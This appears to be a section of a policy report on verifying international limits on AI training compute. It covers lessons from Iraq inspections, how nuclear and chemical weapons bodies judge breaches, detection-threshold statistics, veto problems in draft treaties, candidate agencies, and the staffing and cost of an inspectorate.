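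UNSCOM also listened to Iraqi radio traffic, with foreign help, to learn how Iraq was hiding material from its teams. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used UNSCOM's operations to spy on Iraq's military for its own purposes, and had put equipment in the inspectors' monitoring system without their knowledge. Iraq had for years accused the inspectors of spying. The inspectors had left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and UNSCOM never returned.

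Its successor, UNMOVIC, hired its inspectors as UN staff and paid them from Iraqi oil revenue. Hans Blix, who led UNMOVIC, had one official handle the intelligence that governments provided, and gave them none in return. This made the inspectors more independent but gave governments less reason to help. In December 2002, Blix complained publicly that the United States and Britain were not sharing enough of what they knew.

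Intelligence agencies helped uncover a programme in 1991 that inspectors had missed, but some of what they shared later was wrong. Blix said afterwards that his teams had found something at only three of the sites the agencies suggested, and that none of it was a weapon of mass destruction. The United States invaded Iraq in March 2003 and found none of the stockpiles the agencies had described.

### Rules for the analysis unit

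An AI verification body would need a unit that can use foreign intelligence without depending on it. The unit should seek corroboration before it sends a team to an undeclared site. Suppose one of 1,000 large buildings contains a hidden cluster. A satellite check that flags 90% of real clusters and 5% of innocent buildings would produce about 50 false leads, and any one lead would have less than a 2% chance of being right. Suppose a second check, on ownership records, flags half of real clusters and 2% of innocent buildings. A building flagged by both checks would have about a 31% chance of containing the hidden cluster.

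Requiring both checks would catch the real cluster only 45% of the time. One warning sign should therefore be enough to open a file and question the state, while a full inspection should normally need two.

The calculation also assumes that the checks are independent, so the unit has to record the original source of each piece of information. In February 2003 the American Secretary of State told the Security Council that four sources had described mobile biological weapons laboratories in Iraq. The main source, an Iraqi engineer who had sought asylum in Germany, later admitted that he had made the story up. American military intelligence had already identified another of the four as a fabricator. If two governments send an AI body the same tip, its analysts need to know whether both got it from one informant. They should give the tip less weight if a government refuses to name its source.

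The unit should also record how often each government's tips prove correct. A state could use false tips to send inspectors into a rival's most secret laboratories, or to waste the inspectors' time. If nine of a government's last ten tips led nowhere, its next one should need stronger evidence. But a poor record should not bar a government from sending more tips, because some honest ones will fail when a cluster is moved before inspectors arrive.

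Finally, the analysts should work apart from the inspectors who visit data centres every day. An inspector would receive a location and a question, such as whether a warehouse contains more than 1,000 AI chips, but would not learn who sent the tip. The team should bring only equipment that the host has been able to examine. The government that supplied the tip would learn whether it was right, but would not receive photographs or measurements. These rules are stricter than the MIRI draft treaty, which gives the US and Chinese governments everything, and the body would probably lose some tips because of them. UNSCOM's experience suggests that it would lose more if hosts came to see its inspectors as spies.

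## Who decides that a rule was broken, and who changes the rules?

Suppose a tip leads inspectors to a warehouse that holds 5,000 undeclared AI chips. They can record what they saw, but that doesn't settle whether the state broke the treaty, since a clerk may have forgotten to report a delivery. Somebody has to judge whether it did, somebody has to choose a response, and if the case exposes a badly written rule, somebody has to change it. Governments will want to control these three decisions because they commit governments in a way that the technical work of recording an anomaly does not.

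### Who does what in the IAEA and the OPCW

Both organisations leave the recording to their staff and the judging to their members.

| Act | IAEA | OPCW |
|---|---|---|
| Recording an anomaly | Inspectors report to the Director General, who informs the Board of Governors | Inspectors report to the Director-General, who informs the Executive Council |
| Judging it a breach | The Board's 35 states, by a majority of the votes cast | The council's 41 states, by two-thirds of all members (28 votes) |
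| Choosing a response | The Board can cut off technical help; the UN Security Council can impose sanctions, subject to a veto | All members together can suspend a state's rights, by two-thirds of the votes cast if they can't reach consensus |
| Changing the rule | The Board approves new safeguards, but each state has to accept them | The council recommends technical changes, which take effect unless a member objects |

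Countries with advanced nuclear technology get 13 of the seats on the IAEA's Board, and the IAEA's members elect the other 22 (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024). No country can veto a judgement that a rule was broken at either the IAEA or the OPCW. When the OPCW's members voted to suspend some of Syria's rights in 2021, Russia opposed the suspension and lost by 87 votes to 15.

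Iran's case shows how much time can pass between establishing the facts, declaring non-compliance and imposing sanctions. An exiled opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in August 2002. By November 2003 the IAEA's inspectors had established that Iran had repeatedly failed to declare nuclear material and activities, and the agency's Director General had reported this. The IAEA's Board did not yet call it non-compliance, because Britain, France and Germany were negotiating a halt to Iran's uranium enrichment. After those talks broken down, the Board voted in September 2005 to find Iran non-compliant, by 22 votes to 1 with 12 abstentions. In February 2006 it voted to report Iran to the Security Council, which imposed its first sanctions that December.

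Diplomacy caused most of the delay between recording and judging, and it had a purpose, since Iran suspended enrichment for part of that time. But 52 months passed between the exposure and the sanctions, long enough for more than fifty consecutive 29-day training runs.

### How much certainty is enough?

Before anyone can judge a breach, the parties need to agree on what counts as "adequate" verification, which is a political choice about how much doubt to accept. In the 1963 test-ban dispute over whether to allow three inspections a year or seven, Daley points out, neither figure came from a seismologist. He draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of the politics of nuclear verification, in which she argues that instruments limit what a state can detect, but politicians decide how much of the remaining risk is tolerable.

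A hypothetical example shows why scientists could not settle the choice between three and seven inspections. Suppose seismographs record 70 events a year that could be earthquakes or nuclear tests, and inspectors choose which ones to visit at random. If one event is a test, three inspections have a 4% chance of finding it and seven have a 10% chance. If ten are tests, the chances of finding at least one are 37% and 68%. A government that feared a single test would reject both numbers, while one that feared only a long series might accept seven, or even three if a single discovery would do the cheating country enough harm.

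Doubts about verification also help people who oppose a treaty for other reasons. A state could muffle a nuclear test by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity, but success depended on the geology, the construction work and the cheat's ability to hide other traces. Opponents of a test ban could assume that everything would go well for the cheat, while supporters could stress the difficulties and the consequences of being caught. Daley expects similar arguments about compute. For example, an opponent might refuse to sign until inspectors could rule out a training run split among hundreds of small sites. Some of these objections will expose real defects, and others will be attempts to block the treaty.

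Gallagher's argument has limits, because some standards fail on technical grounds alone. Quarterly visits would be inadequate against a 29-day training run even if politicians declared them adequate.

Daley suggests narrowing the dispute by testing verification tools against agreed methods of cheating before governments commit to positions. The testers would disclose their funding, other teams would repeat the work, and a panel that both sides trust would handle the most sensitive results. The precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing ideas that negotiators later used in the 1996 test-ban treaty. That would be too slow for an AI treaty, so he proposes short cycles of testing that begin unofficially.

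### Four numbers to settle in advance

Negotiators can limit later arguments by writing the detection standard into the agreement. They need to specify the smallest hidden run inspectors must detect, the probability of detecting it, the time allowed, and the number of false alarms honest operators must tolerate. A standard might require a 90% chance of detecting any hidden 10^26 FLOP run within two months, with at most 20 false alarms a year worldwide.

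These numbers depend on one another. In another invented example, inspectors close weekly accounts for 200 sites with 100,000 chips each, or 10,400 accounts a year. At an honest site, the unexplained share of chip-hours averages zero, and measurement errors keep it within two percentage points of zero in about two-thirds of weeks. Two sites a year secretly divert 5% of their chip-hours. The table assumes that the errors follow a bell curve and are independent from week to week, and it counts each diversion as one real alarm.

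| Unexplained share that sets off the alarm | False alarms a year | Chance of catching a cheat in a given week | Weeks needed for a 90% chance | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,650 | 93% | 1 | 1 in 826 |
| 4% | 237 | 69% | 2 | 1 in 120 |
| 6% | 14 | 31% | 7 | 1 in 8 |

Meter accuracy is the same in all three rows. Only the alarm level differs, and that changes the number of false alarms by a factor of more than 100.

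Under a 10^26 threshold, 6% is clearly the best of the three. A cheat with 5% of a site's chips needs 19 months to finish the run, so inspectors can take seven weeks. Under a 10^24 threshold, the same chips would finish in less than six days, before the first weekly account closed. Governments therefore can't choose the threshold first and leave the rest of the standard to engineers.

### Matching the response to the evidence

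Even at the 6% level, seven out of eight alarms are false. A council that treated every alarm as a breach would punish mostly honest operators. But with each further check, the sites still under suspicion are more likely to have committed a real breach.

At the 4% level, one alarm in 120 is real. Suppose the inspectors first ask the operator to explain and rerun some of the declared work, and this clears 95% of the honest sites but also 10% of the cheats. A full inspection then clears 98% of the remaining honest sites and 10% of the remaining cheats. The share of suspected sites that are cheating rises from under 1% to 13% after the rerun and 87% after the inspection. However, the two checks together wrongly clear 19% of the cheats that set off an alarm.

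If *p* is the probability of a breach, a response does more good than harm on average when:

*p* × harm prevented at a cheating site > (1 − *p*) × harm done to an honest site

After the alarm alone, the response has to prevent about 118 times as much harm as it would do to an honest operator. An order to preserve all records could meet that threshold, because it would do an honest operator very little harm. After the rerun, the ratio falls to about seven, which might justify pausing the suspect job for a few days. After the inspection, it is about one-seventh, and members could reasonably consider cutting off the state's chip imports.

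Several proposals have steps like these. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, would begin with compulsory repairs and closer monitoring, then suspend the operator's certification, and finally refer the case to a multilateral enforcement body. Chips that missed a scheduled compliance check would lose some of their capabilities but keep running. Restricting chips remotely would require several parties to sign the order, so that no government could misuse this power alone. Daley mentions extra inspections and the suspension of market access. Neither Gomes nor Daley specifies how strong the evidence must be for each step, though this matters more than the list of penalties.

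A state could also stall at each of these steps, so they need deadlines. The MIRI draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives an accused state 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, compared with ten days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Five days is about a sixth of the 29-day run. If the whole process would take longer than the rest of the run, the suspect job has to stop until the process ends.

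### Could a great power block a finding against itself?

Under the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues, an accused country could block a finding against itself if it sat on the Executive Council. If China suspected an American company of a forbidden training run and found the American explanation unconvincing, it could ask the council for a challenge inspection or a finding of violation. But the council, whose only members at first are the United States and China, acts by consensus, and the draft has no rule that stops the accused from voting. The United States could therefore block both requests, and China could do the same if the roles were reversed. Admitting more countries to the council wouldn't help, because each would get its own veto. Countries outside the council would have no veto.

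The two powers would have to fall back on their own verification of each other. Any member with "credible evidence" of a move towards superintelligence could also take what the draft calls Protective Actions, which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on data centres. Members should try steps such as sanctions first, except in an emergency, and they promise not to retaliate against a measured action. The council would review afterwards whether each action was necessary and proportionate, but this decision also requires consensus, so a great power that bombed a data centre by mistake could block a finding that it had acted wrongly.

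Scher and colleagues spell this out because they think deterrence is central to the agreement, and because states would defend themselves whatever it said. Their candour is useful, but it is hard to believe a nuclear power's promise not to retaliate if another bombs its data centres. They also leave "credible evidence" undefined. In the example above, an alarm at the 6% level might look credible to a frightened government, even though it would be false seven times out of eight.

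*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, is an earlier version of the same plan and has no veto. Its council has 15 members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states. A challenge inspection needs a majority of eight votes. The accused state still votes, but it can block an inspection only if seven other members also withhold their support. This is a better rule for judging violations, but the United States and China have much less reason to accept it.

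Past agreements between great powers have not solved this problem either. The commissions that oversaw the START treaties worked by consensus, and Wasil and colleagues report that the parties settled their disputes under the first treaty through its commission and diplomacy. In January 2023, the United States made its own finding that Russia had broken New START and reported it to Congress. That treaty's commission had not met since October 2021. The IAEA's Board can decide by majority, but the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty don't have to accept full safeguards, so the Board's voting rule has not been tested in a comparable dispute.

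Excluding the accused from the vote works in a council of 15 or 41, but in a council of two it would leave the accuser as the only judge. A treaty between great powers should therefore focus on ensuring that no member can block the technical body's reports, even if it rejects the findings. The body could report to all members that it was unable to explain two million chip-hours, or that a host refused entry on a certain date. A panel with members from neutral countries could add its opinion, and each government would then choose its own response.

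The MIRI draft partly protects the head of the technical body from being dismissed for reporting unwelcome facts, because both powers would have to agree to the dismissal. But each power can also veto the technical body's decisions, so the treaty should state that a factual report is not a decision and that neither power can veto it.

### Changing the rules

If training becomes three times as efficient each year, the compute needed for a given capability falls 27-fold in three years, which is the interval between review conferences in both drafts. So the parties need a way to change thresholds that is faster than amending the treaty.

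The Chemical Weapons Convention provides a precedent. Three schedules in an annex list the chemicals that inspectors monitor most closely. A single member can block an amendment to the main text by voting against it, but the schedules are easier to change. If the Executive Council recommends a change and no member objects within 90 days, the change is approved. If a member objects, all the members decide, by a two-thirds vote if necessary.

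Even this procedure has been slow. Members first changed the schedules in November 2019, 22 years after the convention took effect. They added the Novichok family of nerve agents, which attackers had used against a former Russian spy in England in March 2018. The change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack. If efficiency tripled every year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of almost 12 over that time. Requiring consensus can be even worse. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which states coordinate export controls, requires it, and Wasil and colleagues note accusations that Russia has blocked updates to the arrangement's lists.

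Governments can instead delegate the power to change a compute threshold. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can update thresholds without a full vote of the European Parliament. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, cite this as an example to follow and propose regular expert reviews. The experts would lower the threshold whenever a model matched an earlier one's performance with less compute. For example, if a score that once took 10^26 FLOP now took 4 × 10^25, the threshold might fall to 4 × 10^25. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has settled which tests to use, and want a wide safety margin until testing improves. Developers could delay a reduction by withholding their most efficient models from testing.

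The MIRI draft gives the technical body's director an even faster emergency authority to change the thresholds, the size of cluster that needs monitoring, and the limits on research. A change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it, so either power can end it by withholding approval. Scher and colleagues don't specify whether the director could then reissue the same change. If so, the director could keep a rule in force indefinitely without a vote.

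That would be a lot of power for an official, because small changes in a threshold can determine which companies may compete. Scher and colleagues cite estimates of about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek's R1 and 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. A limit of 4.5 × 10^24 would have allowed the Chinese model and forbidden the American one. An engineer might have good technical reasons for choosing that number, but few people in Washington would believe the choice was technical. The same technical body would also decide which training methods developers may use in monitored runs and which research to ban.

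In the MIRI draft, the council can amend the whole agreement, including the main text, by consensus. At first, the United States and China could therefore rewrite it for everyone else, while other members could only make recommendations. In the version from *If Anyone Builds It*, any single member can block an amendment. Requiring both the council's consent and a two-thirds vote of all members would give members outside the council a vote without letting any one of them block an amendment.

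Governments could agree on a formula for thresholds when they sign the treaty and leave the technical staff to apply it. For example, the threshold could halve each year unless the council voted to keep it. If the council failed to agree, the rule would become stricter instead of slowly losing its effect.

Expiry dates are a good way to limit emergency powers. Gomes recommends them for controls built into chips, so that governments have to renew each mandate as conditions change. They are riskier for the threshold itself, because a state that wanted no limit would only have to block the vote on a new threshold until the old one expired.

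A scientific board could advise on whether halving every year was still the right pace. The OPCW has such a board, which advises its Director-General but has no vote on the rules. It would be harder to find independent members for an AI board, because the companies under inspection hold much of the current knowledge about training. Members should at least disclose their financial interests and publish the reasons for their advice.

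The board should also estimate how well inspectors could enforce each new threshold. After seven annual halvings, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would be below 10^24 FLOP, and clusters too small for satellites to find could cross it in weeks. Before each reduction took effect, governments would need to know whether inspectors could still meet the agreed detection standard, and what extra access inspectors would need if they couldn't.

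## Which existing bodies could start, and what staff and money would they need?

Nobody yet employs inspectors who could enforce a compute threshold. The nearest candidates are national bodies that test AI models, license chip exports or collect reports from developers. As of December 2026, none is known to have both the legal right to enter data centres and the skill to tell what the chips inside are doing.

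### Six candidates

The staff and budget figures below are approximate, and some date from 2025.

| Body | Legal power | Compute data | Staff and money |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | None over developers; it tests models by voluntary agreement | What companies choose to share | About $10 million a year |
| US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) | Licenses chip exports and punishes violations | Export records and some reports on rented computing | Several hundred staff; about $190 million a year |
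| EU AI Office | Can demand documents, evaluate models and, since August 2026, seek fines | Developers' own figures for training compute and energy | More than 125 staff |
| UK AI Security Institute | None over developers | What companies choose to share | More than 100 technical staff; about £66 million a year |
| California's Office of Emergency Services and attorney general | Receive reports; can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation | No compute accounts; developers judge whether they have crossed 10^26 FLOP | No inspectorate for AI |
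| China's regulators | Can keep an AI service from the public until it passes a security assessment | Spread over several ministries | No separate figure known |

CAISI has more experience testing models than any other US government body. It was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when the Commerce Department renamed it but kept most of its duties the same, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*. The name may change again, because a September 2026 order tells agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in official communications, as TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* reports.

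OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI let CAISI test their models, but CAISI can't stop them from releasing a model. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap* (2026) calls this an "expertise-authority gap" between officials who understand the models but have little power and officials who have power but can't evaluate the models. CAISI is also vulnerable to political pressure. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new head after four days because he had worked for Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told it to temporarily stop publishing its evaluations.

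BIS, by contrast, has legal powers and trade records, but its main job is to control where chips go. In September 2024 it proposed a rule close to a compute declaration. Companies would have reported every quarter on planned training runs above 10^26 FLOP and on clusters with a peak speed above 10^20 FLOP/s, which is 100,000 of the chips in the worked example. The rule never took effect. BIS and CAISI both belong to the Commerce Department, so the easiest American start would be to let CAISI's engineers work with BIS's records.

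The EU AI Office has the strongest claim to compute data. A developer must notify it within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross 10^25 FLOP, and must document the training compute and energy used. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover. But the office relies on figures from the developer, and its evaluators examine models and documents without inspecting the chips.

California's SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices, makes them disclose the evidence, and has government bodies check the claims. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), notes that New York and Illinois have followed it. The law counts later training of the same model towards its 10^26 threshold, so companies can't avoid the threshold by splitting one run into two. The penalty is less useful, because a $1 million fine would add less than 1% to the cost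 of a 10^26 run, which uses about $139 million of chip time at the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier.

Asia Society finds that authority is split among several bodies in China too. The Cyberspace Administration registers public AI services, the industry ministry sets technical standards, and the state planning commission handles computing infrastructure. The nearest counterpart to CAISI is a network of research institutes that doesn't test models itself, although some of its members do. If the US sent CAISI's engineers to discuss chip-hours, China would first have to decide which body should meet them.

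### What the White House Accord asks of auditors

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of several technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to monitor their models during training and use, commission independent outside assessments, and set up board committees to read the results, according to Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the Accord is voluntary, though the White House was considering giving it legal force.

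US officials and the six signatory companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) met on 3 December to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White House statement. Each company promised that by the end of 2026 it would have an internal team and an outside auditor checking the safety of its models. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum standards for internal controls, and will aim to have an independent board committee review compliance.

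Auditing a company's safety is a different job from verifying its compute. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit as a check of a developer's claims about misuse, unintended model behaviour, information security and social harms. An auditor could do that well without knowing how many chips trained the model, and the result wouldn't show whether the training run exceeded a compute threshold. Nobody would ask the auditor to search for an undeclared data centre in another country.

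Verification between rivals also needs a different standard of proof, because it has to assume from the start that the other side may be lying. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for audits. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. They can rule out serious deception only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible.

Audits could still help verification. Brundage and colleagues would give auditors access to records of how a company allocates its compute, and those records could use the same format as a future declaration. But the Accord would cover only part of the hardware. Belfield would start a chip register with six companies. Nvidia, Google's parent Alphabet, and Meta are represented in the Accord, but Microsoft, Amazon and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC are not.

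### What Washington and Beijing are discussing

In May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a protocol with China to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*. In September, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)). The channel is meant for urgent messages about AI incidents, and its details were still unsettled when the presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*.

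The Shenzhen meeting added little. In its account, China promised more cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). The understanding on military decisions covers how armed forces use AI, not how developers train it.

Neither the US nor the Chinese government has offered to slow AI development. Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global rules that would constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi called for the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to the Xinhua account quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Xi's language was warmer but included no promise to train fewer or smaller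 models, and China has large state programmes to expand its AI and chip industries.

No known published account of the talks lists verification of training compute as an agenda item. An incident channel could let one government tell the other that an AI system had attacked a hospital, for example, but it would give the recipient no way to check the claim. The channel might still be useful, because officials who have exchanged a few routine messages will find it easier to ask an awkward question about a data centre.

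American and Chinese officials tried such a channel in May 2024, when they held a first dialogue on AI in Geneva, but it did not survive the change of administration in Washington. Asia Society blames this mainly on staffing, because general diplomats ran the talks without the support of bodies that had technical knowledge and authority over frontier models. The change of president seems at least as good an explanation, but the two don't conflict, since a working group of engineers with its own budget is less likely to lapse under a new administration than a meeting of diplomats. Presidents Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

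### Proposed first steps

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to interest both governments. The Safe AI Forum published the paper, which has authors from both countries, on 24 November. Shih and colleagues want to turn broad goals into claims that somebody can check, and they discuss three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. These would correspond roughly to the methods described earlier of inspectors and auditors, cryptographic proofs, and equipment built into chips or data centres. They accept that the methods vary in maturity and need more testing.

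There is some interest in proof in China beyond this paper. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, Dong argues for tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did, and for cryptography that can convince an outsider without revealing the model's weights. These would help authenticate evaluation results but would be much less useful for measuring how many chip-hours went into training.

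The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, has a more detailed plan. It says that, by an optimistic count, barely 50 people in the world work on technical AI verification. IFP wants CAISI and industry to lead a consortium that would set goals, fund teams and build prototypes. It also wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year, roughly eight times CAISI's recent budget, and has previously proposed a staff of 184.

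Researchers mostly lack hardware to experiment on. One advanced AI server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, and IFP thinks an ideal cluster for prototypes might cost tens of millions. The consortium would obtain shared clusters from industry and let researchers tamper with and break them.

The best idea in the plan is a contest. Each team would get a cluster of less than one megawatt, enough for up to about 1,000 H100 chips, and would make mock agreements with the other teams about how to use it. Teams would win prizes for cheating undetected or for proving that somebody else had cheated. This would produce evidence, now almost entirely missing, of how often a tool fails against people trying hard to defeat it. A small cluster can't show how the tools behave with 100,000 chips, so IFP would follow the contest with a complete test data centre and have intelligence agencies look for ways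 round its defences.

IFP doesn't give a cost for that test centre, but it cites a RAND estimate for a different kind of secure data centre, one designed to protect model weights from theft. RAND put the cost at $37–50 million for a proof of concept and $277–345 million for a full version, which gives some idea of the scale.

IFP's plan recommends talks with China about which verification tools to use, but it also recommends tighter export controls that could widen America's lead over China in computing power from about 10 times to well over 100 times. A Chinese official could reasonably suspect tools from such a programme. Russian scientists had the same reason to doubt the American plutonium detector in 2000. Shih and colleagues seem closer to a solution, because they discuss research that both sides can trust. Chinese engineers might, for example, build their own version of each device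 and try to break the American one.

Belfield proposed a slower route in 2024. Government institutes would test frontier models, share methods through an international network, and agree on common safeguards at AI summits. Monitoring would come next, then trial audits of data centres. A parallel track for chips would begin with unique identifiers and a register, then add random audits and, later, security features on the chips.

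Some of this has happened, as institutes do test models and their network still exists under a new name. But staff don't learn to open servers or reconcile chip-hours by testing models, so there is little reason to leave the trial audits until the end. A government could start them at one of its own supercomputers next year.

### How long it might take

Belfield points out that the IAEA settled its model inspection agreement only in the early 1970s, thirteen years after its founding by his count. The Group of Scientific Experts worked on test-ban verification for two decades. But *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report, finds that even on pessimistic assumptions, states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

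The nuclear examples are consistent with this, because much of that time was spent waiting for governments to agree on a treaty. Inspectors under the INF Treaty were ready less than six months after it was agreed. But their job was to recognise missiles, which required no new research. A "serious effort" would also have to involve far more than 50 people.

### The size of an inspectorate

The IAEA has about 2,500 staff and a regular budget of just over €400 million. Roughly €150 million of this pays for safeguards, which have about 275 inspectors, so the cost is about €0.55 million per inspector. The OPCW has about 500 staff, 100 of them inspectors, and a budget of around €85 million, or about €0.85 million per inspector. These per-inspector costs include laboratories, analysts, lawyers and offices as well as salaries, so they are a fair starting point for estimating a new body's budget.

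Suppose a treaty covers 200 sites with 100,000 chips each, roughly the world's present stock of frontier AI chips. Four times a year, six inspectors spend five days on each site, including travel, to test the meters and open servers. That takes 24,000 inspector-days. Sixteen alarms a year each lead to a full inspection by ten people for five days, which adds 800. Ten challenge inspections, each with 20 people for ten days, add another 2,000. The total is 26,800 inspector-days a year.

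Travelling inspectors also have to train, prepare and write reports. If each spends 100 days a year in the field, the body would need 268 of them. If remote monitoring doesn't work, the body would also need two resident inspectors on duty at every site every day, which would take another 664 people working 220 days a year each. The table also includes a pilot with ten volunteer sites, which would have resident inspectors and routine visits but no alarms or challenges.

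| Design | Residents | Travelling inspectors | Total | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot with 10 sites | 33 | 12 | 45 | €25–38 million |
| 200 sites with reliable remote monitoring | 0 | 268 | 268 | €150–230 million |
| 200 sites without it | 664 | 268 | 932 | €510–790 million |

Staffing depends most on the number of sites. If governments lowered the threshold and brought in 10,000 smaller sites, sending two inspectors to each one once for two days would take another 40,000 inspector-days, or 400 more people.

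These estimates leave out the meters and network devices, whose cost nobody knows yet. Even so, money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. At $30,000 each, the chips at the 200 sites would cost $600 billion, and the most expensive inspectorate in the table would cost less than 0.2% of that each year. Finding enough inspectors would be much harder, because the middle design needs more than five times as many as there are people now working on verification technology.

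### Paying and keeping the staff

Andersson Sundén and colleagues put an international inspector's pay at $80,000 to $130,000 a year and a senior AI engineer's at $500,000 to $3 million, or about 4 to 38 times as much.

The body doesn't have to close this gap for everyone, because data centre technicians and electricians can count chips, check seals and trace power cables. A smaller group has to judge whether a training record is plausible or an operator's excuse makes sense. If 50 of the 268 inspectors were in this group, paying them $500,000 each would cost $25 million a year, which the budget could cover. At $3 million each, they would cost $150 million a year, about as much as the rest of the body at the lower estimate.

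Paying a few specialists high salaries would cause resentment, and member governments might refuse to pay an engineer more than their own ministers. Public laboratories and national institutes could instead lend specialists for a year or two while continuing to pay them. This would cost the body less, but a specialist who expects to return to a government laboratory may hesitate to report something that embarrasses that government. Lent staff should therefore not inspect their own country or make the final decision about an anomaly.

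Former employees of AI companies would know the most about how a company might cheat. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for auditors who move from industry to auditing or back. This is sensible for inspectors, but it makes recruitment harder, because an engineer would give up a large salary and couldn't return to it immediately after leaving the body. The body could pay former inspectors while they wait. A year's pay at $500,000 would cost little compared with the loss of a valuable training method.

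An AI body could easily copy another of the OPCW's problems, its seven-year limit on service for most professional staff. The limit exists so that jobs rotate among member states and nobody makes a career there. But it also removes inspectors who have learned how a particular operator behaves and which of its explanations turned out to be false, and that experience becomes more valuable with time. Some turnover would still suit an AI body, because an engineer's knowledge of chips from seven years ago is of limited use.

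With 268 inspectors and a seven-year limit, the body would have to replace about 38 a year. If each needed a year of training, they would spend a seventh of their service in training. A better rule would apply the limit to senior managers, whose posts governments care most about, and let inspectors renew their contracts after an independent review. The body could also keep a list of former inspectors for large or urgent inspections, provided they had not gone to work for a company it inspects.
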